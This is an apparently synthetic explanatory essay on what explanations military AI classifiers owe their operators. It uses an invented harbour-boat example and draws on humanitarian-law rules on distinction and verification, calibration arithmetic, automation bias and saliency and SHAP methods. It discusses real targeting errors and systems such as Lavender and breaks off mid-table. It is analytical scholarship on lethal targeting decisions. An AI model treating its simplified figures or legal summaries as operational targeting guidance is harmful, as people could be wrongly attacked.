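# Explainability Requirements for Military AI: What an Operator Needs in Order to Understand a Classification

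## Classifications in military decision support and why they can be opaque

Explainability requirements for military artificial intelligence (AI) are the laws, policies and proposals under which people who use a machine's output should be able to understand it. Much of this software is decision support, which processes data and offers a person labels, rankings or recommendations but leaves the decision to humans. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The operator of a decision-support system is the person who receives its output and acts on it or passes it to a commander. One common output is a classification, which assigns an object, person or signal to a category such as "armed vessel" or "civilian vessel".

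Armed forces have used decision-support software for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes the older kind, which follows rules that programmers wrote. For example, a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed applies a formula, and anyone who knows the formula can check the result. Newer systems learn from examples. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), Arthur Holland Michel's report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, illustrates the difference with missile warning tools. A rule-based tool tests an object against a short list of criteria such as size, altitude, speed and trajectory. A learned one may measure how closely the object matches the thousands or millions of "missiles" in its training data.

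Holland Michel attributes part of the resulting unpredictability to randomness in learned models. Randomness is usually the lesser problem for a classifier that developers have frozen before deployment, because the classifier returns the same score for the same image every time. The greater problem is that its score for a slightly different image is hard to predict.

### From the sensor to the commander

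In an invented example, a coastal surveillance system monitors the approach to a harbour with cameras, radar and a receiver for the identification signals that many ships broadcast. It labels a small boat "armed patrol boat" with a score of 0.80 because a shape on the deck resembles a gun mount and the receiver picked up no identification signal. The boat may well be a patrol boat, but it could also be a fishing boat whose winch looks like a gun mount.

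The system derives the label from several streams of measurements. Radar gives position and speed, the camera gives an image, and the receiver picks up a message or nothing. Software finds the boat in the image and passes that part to a classifier, a model that developers have trained on pictures people had already labelled with the right category. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it converts an image into a score, until its outputs mostly match those labels. If most of the patrol boats in the pictures had a gun on deck, similar shapes will raise the score for "armed patrol boat", even if nobody decided that they should. If few of the pictures showed fishing boats, training would not have adjusted the parameters to distinguish a gun mount from a winch.

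Data fusion then combines the image result with the other streams. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial platform that does this, Palantir's MetaConstellation, though the account relies on the company's own claims. The platform combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and maritime identification systems, and separate models then extract objects from the images and intelligence from the text.

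Fusing data from several sources can settle a doubtful classification. A boat that looks like a patrol boat but broadcasts the registration of a known trawler is probably the trawler, unless someone is faking the signal. But each source has its own inaccuracies, and the ICRC report warns that combining them can increase the total uncertainty. For example, if a boat broadcasts no signal, the crew may have switched off the transmitter to hide, but the transmitter may also have broken, the boat may be too small to need one, or the receiver may have missed the message. Holland Michel similarly notes that when sensors cannot detect hidden objects, the absence of such objects from the data does not prove that they are absent from the scene.

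An operator who reads the label and then notices that the boat sends no identification signal may also mistake the missing signal for independent confirmation. It is not independent if the system already used it to arrive at 0.80.

The result on the operator's screen reduces all of this to three words and a number. The operator can dismiss it, look for more information or pass it on. Nadibaidze and colleagues list the stages of targeting as designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving, and armed forces can use decision support at every stage. The commander who approves an attack may therefore be several steps removed from anyone who looked at the picture, and may hear only that there is an armed patrol boat off the harbour. Wood and colleagues place the processing of raw intelligence in the "observe" and "orient" phases of the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a widely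 used model of military decision-making. Because the label arrives this early, it can be mistaken for a fact rather than treated as advice.

An operator can also read more into the label than it contains. "Armed patrol boat" might identify what the object is, but the operator might also take it to mean that the boat belongs to a category that the law allows forces to attack, or that it is the particular boat they are looking for, such as the one that laid mines the night before. The image is direct evidence of what the object is, but much less so of its legal category or whether it is that particular boat.

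Correctly classifying a boat's type does not settle its legal position. An armed patrol boat may belong to the coastguard of a neutral state, or its crew may have surrendered. Similarly, the ICRC report notes that a system may correctly detect an enemy soldier whom it would be illegal to kill because he is *hors de combat*, out of the fight through surrender, capture or injury. Holland Michel distinguishes an object's type ("truck") from its identity ("medical truck"), its purpose and its status, and argues that no mathematical definition fully captures any of these. A system that supplies such labels relies on assumptions about what the measurable features mean. A war correspondent, for instance, may visit the same places and speak to the same people as a combatant. The ICRC holds that humans must make the legal determination, and that relying on a single system's output is unlikely to satisfy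 the duty to assess the available information.

A category label does not distinguish between boats of the same class, and a navy may own six of them. Identifying a particular boat takes a hull number, an unbroken track from where someone last identified it, or some other evidence.

### What the score measures, and how labels go wrong

The 0.80 is a confidence score, the number that a model attaches to a label. A typical image classifier first computes a raw number z for each category it has, and then rescales these numbers so that they are all positive and add up to one:

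score for category k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Because the scores are rescaled to sum to 1, a score of 0.80 for "armed patrol boat" leaves 0.20 for all the other categories together. The rescaled scores look like probabilities but may not behave like them. If the system has no category for fishing boats, it must still divide the full score for a fishing boat among the categories it has. Fusion may then raise or lower the score. Holland Michel writes that confidence scores reflect how closely a case matches previously observed patterns, and calls them "an imperfect metric" of whether the prediction is true in that case.

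A score is calibrated if, among all the cases that receive 0.80, the label is right 80 per cent of the time. Developers can check this on test data, but the result carries over only to conditions like those of the test. Suppose that half of the boats in the test data were armed patrol boats and that the score was calibrated there. A score of 0.80 is then four times as frequent among patrol boats as among other boats. If the system is moved to a coast where only one boat in fifty is an armed patrol boat, and nothing else changes, the screen will still show 0.80 for the same evidence. But the odds that the boat is a patrol boat will be 4 × 1/49, or 4 to 49, which is a probability of about 8 per cent.

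Other things can change besides the frequency of each type of boat. Holland Michel notes that even subtle differences in how the data are collected can cause errors, and cites a 2021 press report about a US Air Force targeting system with a supposed success rate of 90 per cent and an actual rate closer to 25 per cent.

A classification system can make two types of error. A false positive assigns an object to a category it does not belong to, as when the system marks a fishing boat as a patrol boat. A false negative misses a member of the category, as when the system marks a patrol boat as a fishing boat. Which error is more frequent depends partly on the threshold, the score at which the system raises an alert. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional and simplified account of an AI-enabled attack, describes an algorithm that rates residents of a town from 1 to 10 on their likelihood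 of belonging to the opposing army. The system classifies everyone who scores seven or more as a member, including a man named Christo, who scores seven. If the threshold were eight, the system would classify him as a civilian, but it would also misclassify any actual fighter who scored seven.

Raising a threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Off the harbour, a false positive can end in an attack on fishermen, and a false negative can leave an armed boat among the ships at anchor. Setting the threshold requires a judgement about which error is worse, and somebody has usually made that judgement before the operator comes on shift.

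The operator is supposed to catch errors that the threshold lets through. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this less likely. In the Airwars story, the rules require the analyst to review the evidence behind Christo's rating, but Christo counts as an imminent threat and the analyst has three minutes. That is too little time to verify the machine translations of his social media posts. The analyst skips the rest of the evidence and confirms the rating, and the command quickly signs off. The story illustrates the problem but does not show how often it happens. According to the ICRC report, after a long run of correct outputs, operators are more likely to dismiss the possibility that the next one is wrong, even when they know the error rate. They also give less weight to uncertainty when the output fits what they already expected. A single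 faulty output can have the opposite effect and lead people to disregard later ones that are probably right.

Automation bias is a separate problem from opacity. A hurried operator can accept the output of a simple rule-based tool without checking it, even when every step is visible.

### Kinds of opacity

A system is opaque to a person who cannot tell how it got from its input to its output. Writers on the subject usually credit Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper with distinguishing three sources of opacity. The first is concealment, as when a company protects a trade secret or a state classifies the design. The second is a lack of technical knowledge, which Burrell calls "technical illiteracy", where the workings are open to inspection but the person inspecting them cannot understand them. The third is a mismatch between how a model processes data and how people reason. For example, a classifier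 may represent a shape on a ship's deck as a pattern spread over thousands of parameters, none of which stands for "gun" or "winch". An engineer with full access to the model may then find no step at which the model confused the two.

These need different remedies. A defence ministry can require access to the design in its contract with the supplier, and it can train its operators, but neither step reduces the mismatch.

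Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, build on Burrell to distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when a human could in principle understand it but the people who have to deal with it cannot. Even experts may be unable to understand it, because a model may contain too many connections to go through and developers may replace it within weeks, before a review is complete. A system is opaque in principle when no human, whether user or developer, can understand it. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both senses, because such a system determines part of its own program during training, and a person does not necessarily oversee the process.

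The claim that nobody could understand the parameters, even in principle, seems hasty. People might still come to understand parameters that nobody wrote, and research might close one of the gaps Wood and Rebera cite, mathematics that is not yet known. An operator with three minutes has little use for the distinction between a system that nobody yet understands and one that nobody can. The distinction matters a good deal to anyone drafting a requirement, because requiring full understanding of a system that nobody can understand amounts to banning it.

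An operator can sometimes catch a mistake even when the system is opaque. Wood and Rebera imagine security services whose opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human reviews the video, sees that the person has no weapon, and corrects the error. The reviewer never learns exactly why the system went wrong, but does not need to, because the video shows that it did. Video may not be enough off the harbour, where a winch and a gun mount can look alike to a person too when seen through haze from several kilometres away.

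Where the operator does need an explanation, it can cover one output or the whole system. An explanation of one output gives the reasons this boat received this label, in this case the deck shape and the missing signal. An explanation of the system covers how it classifies boats in general, including its categories, its training data, and where it tends to make errors. Neither can replace the other. An operator who learns that the deck shape raised the score still does not know whether winches often have that effect, and knowing that the system mistakes one winch in ten for a gun mount is not enough to tell whether it has done so here. Developers have built methods to explain the outputs of learned models, but Holland Michel reports that they have struggled to make the explanations understandable without oversimplifying.

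Researchers, lawyers and armed forces widely agree that the operator should understand the label, but they disagree about what the operator must be told to understand it. The operator's time and screen space are limited, so the display can't include everything. It could show the boat's deck and the reasons for thinking that the shape on it is a gun. It could show which cues moved the score, whether or not they are good reasons for the label. Or it could show how often the system is wrong about small boats at this range, with no explanation of this particular classification. The right choice may depend on who the operator is and what that person has to decide.

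## The view that an operator needs checkable grounds for the label

Several lawyers and philosophers hold, or come close to holding, that an operator needs the grounds for a label, in a form that somebody can check before anyone fires. The grounds are facts about the object being classified. For the label "armed patrol boat", they might be that the boat has a gun on the foredeck and flies the enemy's naval flag. An operator who asks why the screen shows that label may be asking for these facts, or may be asking how the software produced it, in which case the answer might be that a shape on the deck raised the score.

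Supporters of this view argue from the law of armed conflict, under which the legality of an attack depends on the facts about the target and its surroundings and on what the attacker did to find them out. If the boat belongs to the enemy's navy, it is a military target even if the classifier labelled it correctly by accident, and if it is a trawler, a complete account of the computation will not make it a target. Knowing the grounds for a label also helps the operator check it. If the label rests on a shape on the foredeck, the operator can look at the foredeck again, call the boat by radio or send a drone, whereas a score of 0.80 alone gives the operator nothing to check except whether it passes a threshold.

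Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, notes in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that the law also requires reasons of this kind outside war. Police officers must state their evidence for an arrest, and judges write opinions to justify their rulings. He argues that in war, the legality of an action often depends on whether the explanation offered for it is true.

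### What the rules on attack ask for

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and some other countries never joined it, but customary law binds them to many of the same rules.

Distinction is the rule that attackers must tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Neither article gives a figure for how much doubt triggers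 the presumption. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that it reads Article 50 as covering only substantial doubt that remains after an assessment of the information.

These presumptions work only if somebody notices the doubt. A score could be 0.80 rather than 1 because of haze, an unusual hull or a category the developers left out, and the operator would react differently to each.

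Sullivan accepts that software may, on average, distinguish better than people do when a person's status determines whether they may be attacked. He worries about civilians who take a direct part in hostilities and lose their protection while they do. The US Navy's legal handbook does not define direct participation and tells combatants to make an honest determination from all the relevant facts available. A commander can hardly do that with facts that only the software has processed.

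The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage changes as the war proceeds. Sullivan cites Germany's position that abstract calculations of military advantage are impossible, and Canada's that a commander must have an honest and reasonable expectation that the attack will contribute to its objective. He argues that if an opaque system does the weighing, the commander loses an unknown degree of control over it, and nobody can review the result at the time.

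This objection applies to a system that recommends attacks. The classifier off the harbour does not weigh military advantage against civilian harm, but its label affects both sides of the commander's comparison, because sinking a patrol boat brings a military advantage while sinking a trawler brings none, and the people on board count as civilians only if the vessel is a trawler. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggested what an explanation in the terms of this rule might look like. In her example, a weapon reports that it held fire because too many civilians were in the immediate area. A commander can check such a statement by counting the people in the picture, but cannot check a list of parameters this way.

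The third rule concerns precautions in attack. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. It also requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations. Sullivan's argument is strongest on this rule. He writes that commanders can hardly verify a target without knowing what information led to its selection and how that information was weighed.

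Article 57 is a much stronger reason to give a commander the evidence about a target than to tell her how the classifier weighed that evidence. Suppose she has a photograph of a boat, its radar track and a report that the trawler fleet is in port. She can verify the target from these without learning how the classifier combined them. Knowing the weights would help her judge the classifier, but the article requires her to verify what the boat is.

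The Protocol's rules on attack cover fighting at sea only where it may affect civilians or civilian objects on land. Customary rules of naval warfare would govern an attack on the boat itself. They contain a similar duty to verify, and they protect small coastal fishing boats that stay out of the fighting.

### Where verification can go wrong

A boat can wrongly end up on a target list for several reasons, and an explanation that covers one may omit the others. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the process into stages. In the first, legal qualification, somebody decides which class of people or objects forces may attack, such as the vessels of the enemy navy. Somebody then chooses a method and features for sorting individual boats into that class. In the classification stage, these are applied to a particular boat. In the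 last stage, identification and location, the attacker has to establish that the boat in the sights is the one that received the label.

Soldiers who meet their target face to face usually need only one of the last two stages. They recognise either an enemy soldier or a particular person. Wolf points out that decision-support systems tend to need both, because they can classify a target whose whereabouts are unknown at the time. If the harbour system labels a boat and a helicopter arrives forty minutes later, the crew must find the same boat among whatever else is now on the water.

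Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage, since careless work at one would undo careful work at another. In his example, lawyers study the evidence and rightly conclude that a factory is a military objective, but the pilots fly so high for their own safety that they bomb a similar civilian factory instead. NATO made a real mistake of this type in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for a different building.

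The most useful part of his analysis for explanation is the distinction between legally determinative features and proxy features. A determinative feature is the fact that makes the target lawful. If people are lawful targets because they are carrying munitions for an armed group, a system that detects them carrying munitions classifies them by a determinative feature. A proxy only tends to accompany that fact. Even a uniform is a proxy, because soldiers are lawful targets as members of the armed forces, whatever they wear.

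By this test, almost everything the harbour system uses is a proxy. An enemy naval vessel is a military objective because it belongs to the enemy's navy, whether or not it has a gun on deck. The gun is evidence that the vessel is naval, and the missing identification signal is much weaker evidence.

Several weak proxies can together provide strong evidence. Wolf imagines ten features that each correlate slightly with membership of an armed group. A person who shows all ten might have a 90 per cent probability of being a member, and a person who shows nine might have a probability of 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which is absent. But a single contrary feature can outweigh all the others. In his example, the probability falls from 90 to 0.1 per cent if the person is a woman and the group has almost no female members. A display that listed only the nine features in favour would badly mislead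 the operator, even though it was accurate.

Wolf doubts that an operator could retrace how a system combined many proxies, especially in the time available during operations. He considers two other checks more realistic. In one, a plausibility test, the operator looks at the proposed target and some of the underlying data and judges whether the proposal looks right. In the other, the operator checks a feature that the system has not used, as Israeli operators of the Lavender system reportedly did when they confirmed that a proposed target was male. Both checks require access to facts about the target.

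The law requires only feasible precautions, which Wolf interprets as a comparison between the civilians a precaution would save and the military disadvantage it would cause. Halving the errors of a system that is wrong about two targets in ten would prevent ten mistakes in every hundred targets. Halving those of a system that is wrong about one in a hundred would prevent one mistake in every two hundred. The first improvement justifies twenty times as much delay, other things being equal. By the same comparison, an operator who has an hour before the boat could do any harm must check it more thoroughly than one who has ninety seconds. Wolf's wider purpose is to show that much can be done to reduce errors before the operator is involved, for example by choosing better features, which weakens any claim that the display alone has to prevent them.

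### When opacity breaks the law

Kwik and van Engers argue in *Algorithmic fog of war* that a state using a fully opaque model may be unable to meet its legal obligations, even though no treaty prohibits such models. During development, they argue, the state has to establish that the weapon can distinguish civilians from military targets, and a test score alone does not show whether the model has learned the right thing. They compare this task to an exam in which students must give reasons for their answers. At deployment, the legal test is what harm the commander expected, and a commander who cannot foresee what the weapon will do has no sound basis for an expectation. After an incident, the state must find the cause, prevent a repetition and punish serious violations.

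Punishment is the hardest of these, because criminal law generally requires intent or at least awareness of a risk. One example is the American case of Michael Coscia, who was convicted for using a trading program that placed fake orders. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for a program with that function. If he had asked only for profit and the program had learned to place fake orders by itself, intent would have been far harder to prove. An opaque system can therefore protect its users from punishment because they don't know what it is doing.

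However, Kwik and van Engers disagree with Sullivan about what to expect of a commander at the moment of use. They think it unreasonable to expect a commander to interpret an algorithm when lives are at stake, and want developers to interpret it beforehand and pass on rules about when not to use the weapon. In their view, the commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in the situation at hand.

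Their conclusion does not directly apply to an operator reading a label, because they write mainly about robots and leave aside software that only advises. A person using a robotic weapon must judge before launch, by forecasting how the machine will behave, whereas an operator using decision support judges after the output, when there is a particular boat to look at. Asking for the grounds at that point is a much smaller demand than asking for an audit of the algorithm. If the system records what it displayed, investigators can also find out afterwards which facts the operator had and which he ignored, so "the computer said so" becomes a weaker defence.

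### What the operator would have to see

These rules imply that, for verification, a display of grounds should show the observations that support the label, along with the source, age and weight of each. The source matters because a reading from a faulty receiver supports nothing, and the age matters because whether a target is lawful depends on the circumstances at the time of the attack. The weight matters because a proxy may be strong or weak. Because of the presumption of civilian status, the display should also show contrary and missing evidence, without which the operator cannot tell how much doubt remains.

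For the boat off the harbour, the display might contain the following invented entries.

| Item | Entry for the boat |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Raised shape on the foredeck; no identification signal |
| Source | Harbour camera at four kilometres, in haze; shore receiver, working normally |
| Age | Image six minutes old; receiver reading current; radar track unbroken since the image |
| Weight | Deck shape moderate, because winches on local trawlers look similar; missing signal slight, because many small boats here broadcast nothing |
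| Contrary evidence | Slow, looping course, as of a boat towing a net |
| Missing evidence | Hull number, flag, reply to a radio call, whereabouts of the fishing fleet |

Nothing in the first row shows whose boat it is, so the operator has no grounds yet for calling it a lawful target. The last row suggests making a radio call next, which would take little effort.

"Weight" here means how strongly a fact supports the conclusion on this coast, not how strongly it moved the classifier's score. The missing signal may have moved the score a lot even though it hardly supports the conclusion.

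The operator does have to know which evidence the score already includes. On the coast described earlier, a score of 0.80 means odds of only 4 to 49, or about 8 per cent, that a boat is a patrol boat. Suppose the score already takes into account a missing signal, which is three times as frequent among patrol boats as among other boats. An operator who counts it again will raise the odds to 12 to 49, or about 20 per cent, when the right figure is still 8 per cent. If a drone then shows a gun barrel, and such a sighting is twenty times as frequent among patrol boats, the correct odds rise to 80 to 49, or about 62 per cent, provided that the drone's errors are independent of the first camera's. More than one in three boats with the same evidence would still be something else.

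Filling in much of the table requires no access to the model's internals. Sensors already record times and positions, and before the operation begins a lawyer can list the facts that ought to be present. Finding contrary evidence is harder, because a classifier trained to produce a label does not also produce evidence against it. Somebody has to build a search for evidence such as slow, looping courses, or an analyst has to think to check for it.

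Six rows also take time to read, and the Airwars analyst had three minutes. If the display has to be shorter, it seems better to keep the last two rows, because an operator who has just read "armed patrol boat" can usually find support for that label without help.

### If the grounds are known, why use a learned model?

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, the philosopher Robbins (2019) agrees that the decision is what needs justifying, and he objects to the common principle that AI must be explicable. He would ask his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing, because only the hitting caused harm. He concludes that a requirement to explain should apply to harmful decisions, whoever or whatever makes them.

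For decisions that need an explanation, he wants one that gives a person the considerations behind the result, so that the person can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it. Neither a description of the mechanism nor a correct result is enough. For example, if a chess player chooses the best move because it makes the pieces look balanced, nobody should take that player's advice on the next move, even though this one was good.

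Robbins argues that a person can use such an explanation only if they can tell acceptable considerations from unacceptable ones. A loan officer, for instance, must know that an applicant's income compared with rent is relevant and that height is not. But if people already know which considerations should decide a case, programmers can write them into an ordinary rule-based program whose reasoning anyone can read, which makes a learned model redundant. Robbins concludes that learned models should be used only for decisions that need no explanation.

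The third step fails for labels that depend on perception. A naval officer knows that a mounted gun is relevant, but that doesn't enable her or any programmer to specify which arrangements of pixels show a mounted gun in haze, at an angle, or half hidden by a wheelhouse. People recognise guns without being able to state the rule, and developers train classifiers because nobody has managed to write it down.

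Robbins himself discusses a perceptual case, in which software sorts photographs of moles into malignant and harmless and can outperform dermatologists. He thinks this software doesn't need to be explainable, partly because doctors find it hard to say what a malignant mole looks like and partly because a positive result leads only to a biopsy. The second reason matters more, because the software is used only to select patients for biopsy, and the biopsy gives doctors checkable grounds for the diagnosis.

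This suggests dividing the work off the harbour according to how the label is used. An opaque classifier is acceptable if its label only sends a drone for a closer look, because the drone then checks the label, like the biopsy. If the label goes straight to a commander who may open fire, someone must supply the grounds first. Learned models can still detect guns, flags and hull numbers separately, while a written rule or a person combines the findings. The operator can then check each finding against the picture.

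The argument has a second gap, because people can often judge a reason they could not have listed in advance. Direct participation in hostilities has no agreed definition, but a lawyer who hears that a man was carrying ammunition to a gun crew can tell that this counts as direct participation.

Robbins's catch applies more strongly to systems that rate people by weak proxies. Wolf cites press reports that Israel treated frequent changes of phone or address as signs of membership in an armed group. An operator who reads that a man changed his phone three times cannot tell from this whether he is a fighter. The operator can check the fact, but its relevance depends on the statistics behind it. Robbins allows that a model might find a real indicator this way, just as it might find that eye colour predicts a disease. But the correlation justifies nothing until somebody has tested it, and after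 that programmers could add it to a written rule. A display of the grounds for such a target might look complete and still leave the operator unable to judge the label.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, keeps Robbins's focus on the decision but still allows opaque models. He argues that a person must be able to explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system, even if the system helped. This rules out letting software effectively decide while a human only checks its output. Software could still flag a boat if the operator then builds the case from the photograph, the track and the radio call. The operator needs time and sensors for this, and a state that buys the software to save on both may not provide enough of either.

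### Whether people can explain their own decisions

The demand for reasons may look unfair if people can't explain their own choices either. Kovite (2019) makes this objection in *I, Black Box*, citing psychology experiments. In one, students memorised pairs of words. Those whose list included "ocean" and "moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent, but they said they chose it because of its box or because their mothers bought it. In another, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then had to justify their choice, sometimes after the experimenter had secretly swapped the pictures. Participants noticed only a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases, they readily gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

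Kovite, a military lawyer, connects this with two American attacks in Afghanistan. In 2011 soldiers thought they saw men building a fighting position, at least one with a weapon on his back, and their commander authorised an air attack. The people they saw were girls cutting grass with sickles. The soldiers had come under attack in that area every day of the previous week, and Kovite thinks this probably affected what they saw. In 2015 US forces struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz and killed about forty civilians. Before the strike, a member of the aircrew asked whether the nine people outside the building might be civilians. The man on the ground replied that they were hostile because the Taliban controlled the compound. Kovite argues that software able to explain its classifications might be easier to correct than people making such judgements.

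The psychological evidence is a problem for anyone who demands a true account of what caused a decision and believes that humans provide one. It is much less of a problem for anyone who demands checkable grounds, as Kovite's own cases show. In the 2011 case, the stated ground was that armed men were digging in, and a closer look would have shown that this was false, whatever was going on in the soldiers' minds. At Kunduz, the reply was circular because it based the people's status on the assumption that the crew had just questioned, and anyone who heard it could have pointed that out.

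An even better example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of an American missile attack was false. He said that five missiles were too few for a real attack, that the warning system was new, that the message had passed its checks suspiciously fast, and that ground radar showed nothing. Kovite suspects that Petrov acted more on a gut feeling than on these reasons. That may be true, but the reasons were good, and another officer could have checked them, including the lack of radar evidence.

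She conjectures that a "well-designed" algorithm would have avoided the errors, but a classifier trained mostly on a week of attacks might have shared the soldiers' bias.

A stronger reply, from the philosophy of self-knowledge, is that humans and machines are not equally opaque. People who give a reason usually commit themselves to it, and others criticise them if they act against it later. An officer who explains that she held fire because nobody could read the hull number will face questions if she fires the next day when the number is again unreadable. Some experimental evidence supports this. When participants in a face-swapping experiment saw the same pictures again, they tended to choose the face they had mistakenly defended as their own choice. The reason they had invented had begun to guide their behaviour. A separate program that explains a classifier's output after the fact does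 not change how the classifier behaves.

This makes people's reasons a better guide to their future conduct, which helps anyone who works with them, but it does not make the reasons right. A soldier may act consistently on a bad reason. The criticism that keeps people in line is also weaker in war, because those who know that a decision was wrong may be dead or on the other side.

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, gives a more practical answer in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). He grants that people make mistakes, and probably make more as the pace of war increases. But others can identify, understand and learn from a human error, whereas it may be impossible to find out what went wrong in an AI process, at least in time to prevent a repetition.

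The contrast is less sharp than Boothby suggests. Kovite's experiments imply that a soldier's account of an error may be sincere but mistaken, while engineers can run a frozen classifier again on the same image, which nobody can do with a soldier. Learning from an error requires a record of the information available to the person or system. Boothby's point is strongest for a system that leaves no such record.

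### Relying on a system that the state has issued

States that have joined the Protocol must review new weapons for their legality, and Boothby notes that commanders are traditionally entitled to assume that their equipment complies with the law. He asks whether this still holds when a human decision relies on output that nobody can explain, or whether the opacity taints the decision. He also raises the possibility that a system gave the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and may later apply the same logic with disastrous results.

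He tentatively answers that the commander may rely on the state's judgement within the limits that the review and the instructions for use set. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set thresholds for it according to the system's function and the consequences of failure. He thinks the threshold would generally have to be high or very high for a system that supports the use of force.

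This is reasonable, since no operator can repeat a weapons review on a night watch, but the review only settles whether forces may use the classifier in waters like these. It took place before the boat appeared, so it cannot establish what the boat is. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide upon the attack must verify the target. A commander who relies on the state's judgment that the system is lawful still has to find out whether there are fishermen on board.

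## The view that an explanation must be true to the model

A display can list good reasons for a label that the classifier reached in some other way. Suppose that whenever the classifier produces the label "armed patrol boat", a separate program searches the picture for a gun, a grey hull and a naval flag, and lists what it finds. The list may be accurate and the label correct, but the operator still does not know what the classifier responded to.

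Many computer scientists think an explanation should supply this information. They call an explanation faithful if it reports what actually drove the output, and merely plausible if it convinces the reader without doing so. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes a common definition by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, in which a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". An explanation can fail to meet this definition by including something that played no part in the reasoning or by leaving out something that did.

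### Right for the wrong reason

The main argument for faithfulness is that a model can be right by accident, and an explanation that is only plausible will not reveal it. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compare such models to Clever Hans, a horse from around 1900 that seemed able to count but took the answers from the questioner's reactions. In one of their examples, a classifier that won a well-known image recognition contest often recognised boats by the water, trains by the rails, and horses by a copyright watermark that was on many of the horse pictures. The organisers overlooked the watermark for years, and the classifier did well because the test pictures had it too.

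*Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a similar failure in medicine. A model that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognise a particular X-ray machine, which an intensive care unit used mostly for high-risk patients. Its performance fell sharply when researchers tested it on outside data.

If most of the patrol boats in the harbour system's training pictures were docked at a naval quay, the system may have learned to recognise the quay, which is as irrelevant as water but, unlike water, would help it tell a patrol boat from a trawler. It would still do well on test pictures from the same collection. When a patrol boat docks at that quay, the separate program correctly lists the gun, the hull and the flag, so nothing looks wrong, whereas a faithful explanation would show that the system relied on the quay.

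The difference matters when the model classifies other boats. It may label a trawler docked for repairs an "armed patrol boat", and a patrol boat on the open sea a "fishing boat". An operator who checks the reasons for a label will probably catch the first error, because the trawler has no gun. The second is much harder to catch this way, since people rarely ask for reasons to leave a fishing boat alone.

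Operators will find it hard to spot such a flaw because they see one alert at a time and most alerts may be right. Engineers can look for it before deployment. Samek and Müller note that in extreme cases, explaining a single test image can expose a faulty classifier, whereas ordinary performance tests need large datasets. Those datasets may also contain the flaw, as the horse pictures did.

Operators, by contrast, can use a faithful account to see which cues the score already includes, so that they do not count the missing identification signal twice.

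### Heatmaps

Most explanation methods are post-hoc, meaning a separate procedure produces the explanation after an opaque model has given its output. For images, the explanation is usually a saliency map, a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the output.

One way to make such a map is to cover parts of the image and see how the classifier's score changes. RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) makes thousands of copies of the image and hides a different random set of patches in each. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the score for the chosen label. Each pixel receives roughly the average score of the copies in which it was visible. If the score for "armed patrol boat" falls whenever a patch covers the foredeck, the foredeck pixels get a high average and appear red. RISE needs no access to the model's internals, so a defence ministry could run it on a classifier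 whose design the supplier keeps secret.

Other methods do use the internals. Gradient methods calculate how much a very slight change in each pixel, or in each pattern the network has detected, would change the score. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the score to the pixels, dividing the score at each layer among the connections that contributed to it.

A heatmap shows an operator where to look. If the red area covers the foredeck, it is worth zooming in there, and if it covers the quay, the operator has a reason to distrust the label. The map does not show what the classifier detected in that area, which could be a gun, a winch or just a sharp edge. Hiding patches also leaves holes in the picture that are unlike anything in the training data, so the hole, rather than the missing gun, may cause part of a fall in the score.

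### What a share of the score means

Feature attribution estimates how much each input cue contributed to the output, and it also works on inputs other than images. One popular method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), generates many slightly altered versions of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula, such as a weighted sum of the cues, to the results. The weights serve as the explanation. They describe the model's behavior only for inputs close to the original, and only as accurately as the formula fits the results.

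Another popular method, SHAP, adapts a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The share of cue i is

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here N is the set of all n cues, S is any group of them that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when only the cues in S are present. The formula gives the average amount the score rises when cue i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the cues one at a time.

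Suppose that the harbour system uses only two cues and gives these scores for "armed patrol boat":

| Cues present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Deck shape alone | 0.30 |
| Missing signal alone | 0.20 |
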